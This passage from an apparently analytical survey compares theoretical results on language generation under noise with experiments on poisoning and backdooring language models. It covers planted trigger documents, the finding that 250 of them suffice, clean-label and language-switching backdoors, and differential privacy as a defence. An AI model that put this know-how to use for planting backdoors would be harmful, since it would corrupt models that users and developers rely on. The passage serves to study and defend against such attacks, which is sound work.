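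The measurements cannot show which regime applies, because the regimes differ only in what happens as the data grows without limit, and four years of rising shares are compatible with any later trend. Shares measured on the web may also differ from those in training sets, because developers filter what they crawl and give some sources more weight than others. Dolezal and colleagues note that the later stages of training mostly use newly generated data, and its error rate depends on how developers make and check it.

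An average over the whole web can also hide what happens on a single topic. The Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. If an average Common Crawl snapshot included all of them, they would make up about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 1.6 billion pages with enough text for Visokay and colleagues to analyse. But on some of the narrow questions that Alyukov and colleagues asked, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia, the specific claims appeared only in the network's articles.

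## How far the insertion model describes a poisoning attack

Raman and Raman proved that for every countable collection of languages, some generator eventually recovers from any finite number of false strings. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text the models were trained on. These results are compatible because the clean data in the experiment never include the trigger, so they don't outweigh the planted documents the way clean data eventually outweigh the false strings in the theorem. This comparison is an inference from the two papers' definitions, since the theorem came before the experiment and does not deal with triggers.

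| | Insertion game | Backdoor experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | any function from examples to strings | a neural network trained by gradient descent |
| When success counts | after an unknown finite time | when training stops |
| Who chooses what the output is about | the generator | the user, through the prompt |
| Which outputs count as successes | valid strings that have not yet appeared | any suitable response, even if it repeats training text |
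| What the attacker adds | invalid strings | any documents, valid or not |
| What the clean data cover | every valid string, sooner or later | ordinary text without the trigger |

### Clean data that never mention the trigger

For the pair of even and odd languages, 503 distinct examples are enough to overcome 250 false ones. Every number except 2 and 4 belongs to only one of the two languages, so nearly every clean example is evidence against the other language.

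A small change to the example adds a trigger. Each string is now the word "plain" or the word "trigger", followed by a number. In the normal language, which is the target, the number is always even. In the backdoored language, it is even after "plain" and odd after "trigger". The clean data are a million strings such as "plain 2" and "plain 4", and an attacker adds 250 strings such as "trigger 1" and "trigger 3".

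All the clean strings belong to both the normal language and the backdoored one, so they give no evidence about which is the target, however many there are. The data fit the normal language if 250 strings are false, and the backdoored language if none are.

In the insertion game this does no harm. The generator chooses its own outputs, so it can keep producing "plain" followed by new even numbers, which are valid in both languages. The rules also require the adversary to show every valid string eventually, including "trigger 2", "trigger 4" and so on without end, and these soon outnumber the 250 false strings. If a user types "trigger", however, the generator no longer chooses how the string begins. If the corpus also contains no trigger strings except the attacker's, no method can guarantee that the generator continues with the right kind of number.

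Clean examples that contain the trigger would help. If at most 250 strings are false, 501 distinct strings that begin with "trigger" are always enough to determine what should follow it, so 251 clean ones would be enough to outnumber the attacker's 250.

This reasoning fits the main finding of the experiment, but it does not explain why 250 documents worked and 100 failed. In the example, one planted string already carries more evidence about the trigger than all the clean data. A real model presumably starts with a default of writing normally after an unfamiliar string, which the planted documents have to overcome, and the game has no equivalent of this default.

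The experiment also required the models to generalise what they learned about the trigger to new text. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues tested the models on 300 other pieces of text with the trigger appended. In the language-switching experiment, the learned response was also specific to the trigger, and the models kept writing English after a different string that looked similar.

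### Adding prompts to the game

Kleinberg and Mullainathan included a version in their original paper in which the adversary also supplies a prompt at each step, and the generator has to continue it into a new valid string. They proved that some generator eventually does so for every countable collection, as long as each prompt has infinitely many valid continuations in every language. Li and colleagues point out that this generator must eventually complete prompts it may never have seen. In their version, the generator has to be right about a prompt only after it has seen enough examples with that prompt.

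Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved their result for clean data, but the finite-edit proof of Mehrotra and colleagues appears to extend it to finite noise. Adding or removing finitely many strings still leaves every prompt with infinitely many continuations, so the prompted generator also works on the edited languages. Some generator would then eventually be unaffected by the 250 planted strings, even when the user types the trigger. The argument still requires every valid string, including those with the trigger, to appear in the data, so it gives little assurance about a real corpus.

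Butoi and Cotterell bound the number of examples needed for finite collections of languages. They treat a prompt as the beginning of a string and its valid continuations as a language. For languages recognised by finite automata, their bound is the same with prompts as without. However, the examples must all begin with that prompt, so the guarantee does not cover a trigger that no clean text contains. They analyse noise and prompts separately, but the counting argument for noise seems to apply to one prompt at a time, with each false string adding at most one example per language.

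For other kinds of language, the number of examples needed may depend on the prompt, and may have no upper limit if there are infinitely many prompts. For example, two languages could share ten continuations of one prompt, a thousand of another and a million of a third.

Butoi and Cotterell also study a generator that can ask a limited number of questions about which strings are valid and always gets a true answer. In the example above, one question, "is 'trigger 1' valid?", is enough. A developer testing a model asks similar questions but doesn't know the trigger. Suppose the collection has one backdoored language for each of a million possible triggers. If the target is the normal language, each question about a trigger rules out only one backdoored language. Butoi and Cotterell construct a similar collection, in which even the best-chosen question may rule out only one language.

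### What "some generator" and "eventually" leave out

The generators in the proofs compare the data with a list of candidate languages. Gradient descent has no such list. It adjusts a network's weights in small steps to make the training text, including the planted text, more probable. The theorem guarantees only that some generator succeeds, so the failure of one network trained this way cannot refute it, but it also gives no reason to expect that gradient descent will find that generator.

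Racca and colleagues explain that the framework leaves out architectures and training algorithms. Even the finite-edit algorithm, whose only queries are membership queries, needs the list.

The theorem also guarantees success only after some finite time, and training may stop before then. For some collections, the generator may need more examples than any corpus contains.

The limits on the number of mistakes in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* narrow this gap because they hold at every step. But in that game, the generator receives a new example after every output and can learn from it. A released model may answer millions of prompts without further training, and an attacker who has found one prompt that triggers bad behaviour can use it repeatedly.

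### Planted text that the model repeats

Poisoning can work simply by getting a model to repeat a false claim from its training data. The theorem does not address this, because only new strings count as successful outputs. A generator that succeeds in the game therefore stops repeating its examples, whether they are true or false.

A useful model cannot follow that rule, because it should repeat the boiling point of water but not a planted claim about a vaccine. It therefore has to sort its examples into true and false. The game never requires this sorting, which is sometimes impossible, as with the languages "all numbers but 1" and "all numbers but 2".

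The finite-edit generator treats the planted strings as members of the target, and it succeeds only because it is not allowed to repeat them. A chatbot that accepted every planted claim would be poisoned even if all its *new* statements were true.

### Poison made of valid strings

In the insertion game, a string is corrupt only if it is invalid. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes "clean-label" attacks on classifiers, in which every poisoned example has its correct label. These attacks are harder to carry out than attacks that use wrong labels, and researchers have studied them less for text.

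Text generators can also learn a backdoor from documents that look natural. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English-French models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor in the pretraining data. They put a trigger of three Latin words into ordinary English text and continued the text in French or German. The 1.5-billion-parameter version switched language after the trigger about 90 per cent of the time.

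Whether such a document is noise depends on how the target K is defined. If K is the set of natural texts, a page that changes from English to French may well belong to it. If it does, the stream contains no false strings, and the model makes no mistake when it switches to French.

A stricter definition could make K a set of pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a suitable response. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a backdoor attack as adding pairs that join an input containing a trigger to a response the attacker chose. The trigger may be a word, a style of writing or a grammatical pattern. Under this definition the planted pairs count as false, but the clean pairs still give no information about inputs with the trigger. The definition also does not cover subliminal learning, where the number lists are suitable responses to their prompts and yet pass on a trait.

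*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second language H, which contains harmful strings. H may overlap with K, so a string can be both valid and harmful. The adversary shows examples of both languages with correct labels, and the generator has to produce new strings that belong to K but not to H. If only finitely many such strings exist, it has to signal that it has no safe output.

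They argue that this task is at least as hard as identifying a language. Their reduction has a gap, because it assumes that every wrong language has been eliminated by some finite time. There may be infinitely many wrong languages, so such a time may not exist. But a direct argument, similar to another of their proofs, shows that the task is impossible for some countable collections of languages.

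1. For each number i, one possible target contains all the positive whole numbers and also −1 to −i. One possible harmful language contains all the positive even numbers and also 1 to i.
2. The adversary picks some i and shows −1 to −i early on. The only safe new strings are then odd numbers above i, so the generator must eventually output one of them.
3. The adversary raises i past that number, which makes it harmful, and starts again from step 2.
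4. If this continues forever, the adversary has shown every positive and negative whole number as an example of the target, and every positive one as harmful. The collection includes these two languages as well. The generator has produced harmful strings infinitely often, although every negative number was safe.

Without the harmful language, the generator could simply have output new positive numbers.

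Safe generation becomes possible if every candidate target has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The generator can then use the first harmful language on the list that contains all the harmful examples so far as its guess for H. This guess eventually settles on a language that contains all of H. In ordinary generation, choosing a language that is too large leads to invalid outputs, but here it only makes the generator avoid more strings than necessary.

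This work accounts for the difference between valid and acceptable text, but it requires accurate labels. It could describe a developer with a reliable collection of harmful examples, but not a poisoning attack, because an attacker does not label planted documents as harmful.

### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect a learner's output. People usually use it to keep a model from revealing personal data, but the limit also applies to planted examples. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied it to the generation game in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*. If two streams differ at one step, the probability of any particular result may differ by a factor of at most exp(ε), so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The paper gives a private generator that succeeds with probability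 1 on clean data for every countable collection.

This definition implies that the private generator also tolerates finite noise. If a stream contains n false strings, replacing each one with a repeat of some valid string gives a clean stream, on which the generator fails with probability zero. The two streams differ at n steps, so the generator fails on the noisy one with probability at most exp(nε) times zero, which is zero.

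This kind of privacy guarantee also applies to triggers, because its limit covers the whole trained model and therefore the model's responses to every prompt. The developer does not need to know the trigger.

Useful protection requires very strong privacy. With ε = 1, replacing 250 documents could multiply the probability of a harmful response by exp(250), or more than 10¹⁰⁸, which is effectively no protection. Keeping the factor down to 2 would require an ε of about 0.003. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that for some collections of k languages, a private generator needs on the order of k/ε examples, while a non-private one needs only one. With 1,000 languages and this ε, that is several hundred thousand examples. *Private Uniform Language Generation* (2026) studies which collections, including infinite ones, still allow uniform generation under privacy.

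Like the certificates from splitting the data and voting, privacy limits how far planted examples can change the outcome, but it does not ensure that the model would have responded well without them.

### What the insertion model gets right

The insertion model assumes almost nothing about how an attacker works, so its guarantees also cover insertion attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks it tests.

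The impossibility results are equally general. In the example with 101 remainder classes and a noise rate of 1 per cent, no architecture, training method or amount of data can ensure that the generator eventually stops making mistakes. But the proof shows only that some collections have this property, and nobody knows whether the possible versions of a real language, or of a body of factual claims, resemble them.

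The theory also separates the number of false strings from their share of the data, which many poisoning experiments had not done. This distinction helps explain the backdoor result. The planted documents were a tiny share of the largest model's training documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and adding clean text would have made that share smaller still. But they were presumably all or nearly all of the documents that contained the trigger, and ordinary clean text would not have changed that. For learning what follows the trigger, the data therefore resemble a stream with a high constant noise rate, even though the number of planted documents is finite.

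Most of the theorists make modest claims about practice. Raman and Raman call insertion a "simple, but natural noising process" and do not present it as a model of a particular attack. Mehrotra and colleagues say they take an "abstract viewpoint" that they hope to bring closer to practice. They consider finite noise a "particularly strong" assumption when training data is unlimited.

Li and Zhang write that their separation between clean and noisy data "suggests that noisy labels fundamentally affect the generation ability of language models". That claim is hard to justify from the theorem, because any set of languages that real models could represent is countable and so keeps its non-uniform guarantee with noisy data.

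Butoi and Cotterell acknowledge that a language model trained on a real corpus may not meet their assumptions, and suggest that *constrained generation* fits them better. In this setting, a program accepts an output only if it matches a fixed grammar or data format. Each output is therefore either valid or invalid, there may be only a few candidate formats, and the program can correctly answer queries about them. An attacker who inserts malformed records into the training examples closely resembles the adversary in the theorem, because ordinary clean records show what the format is.
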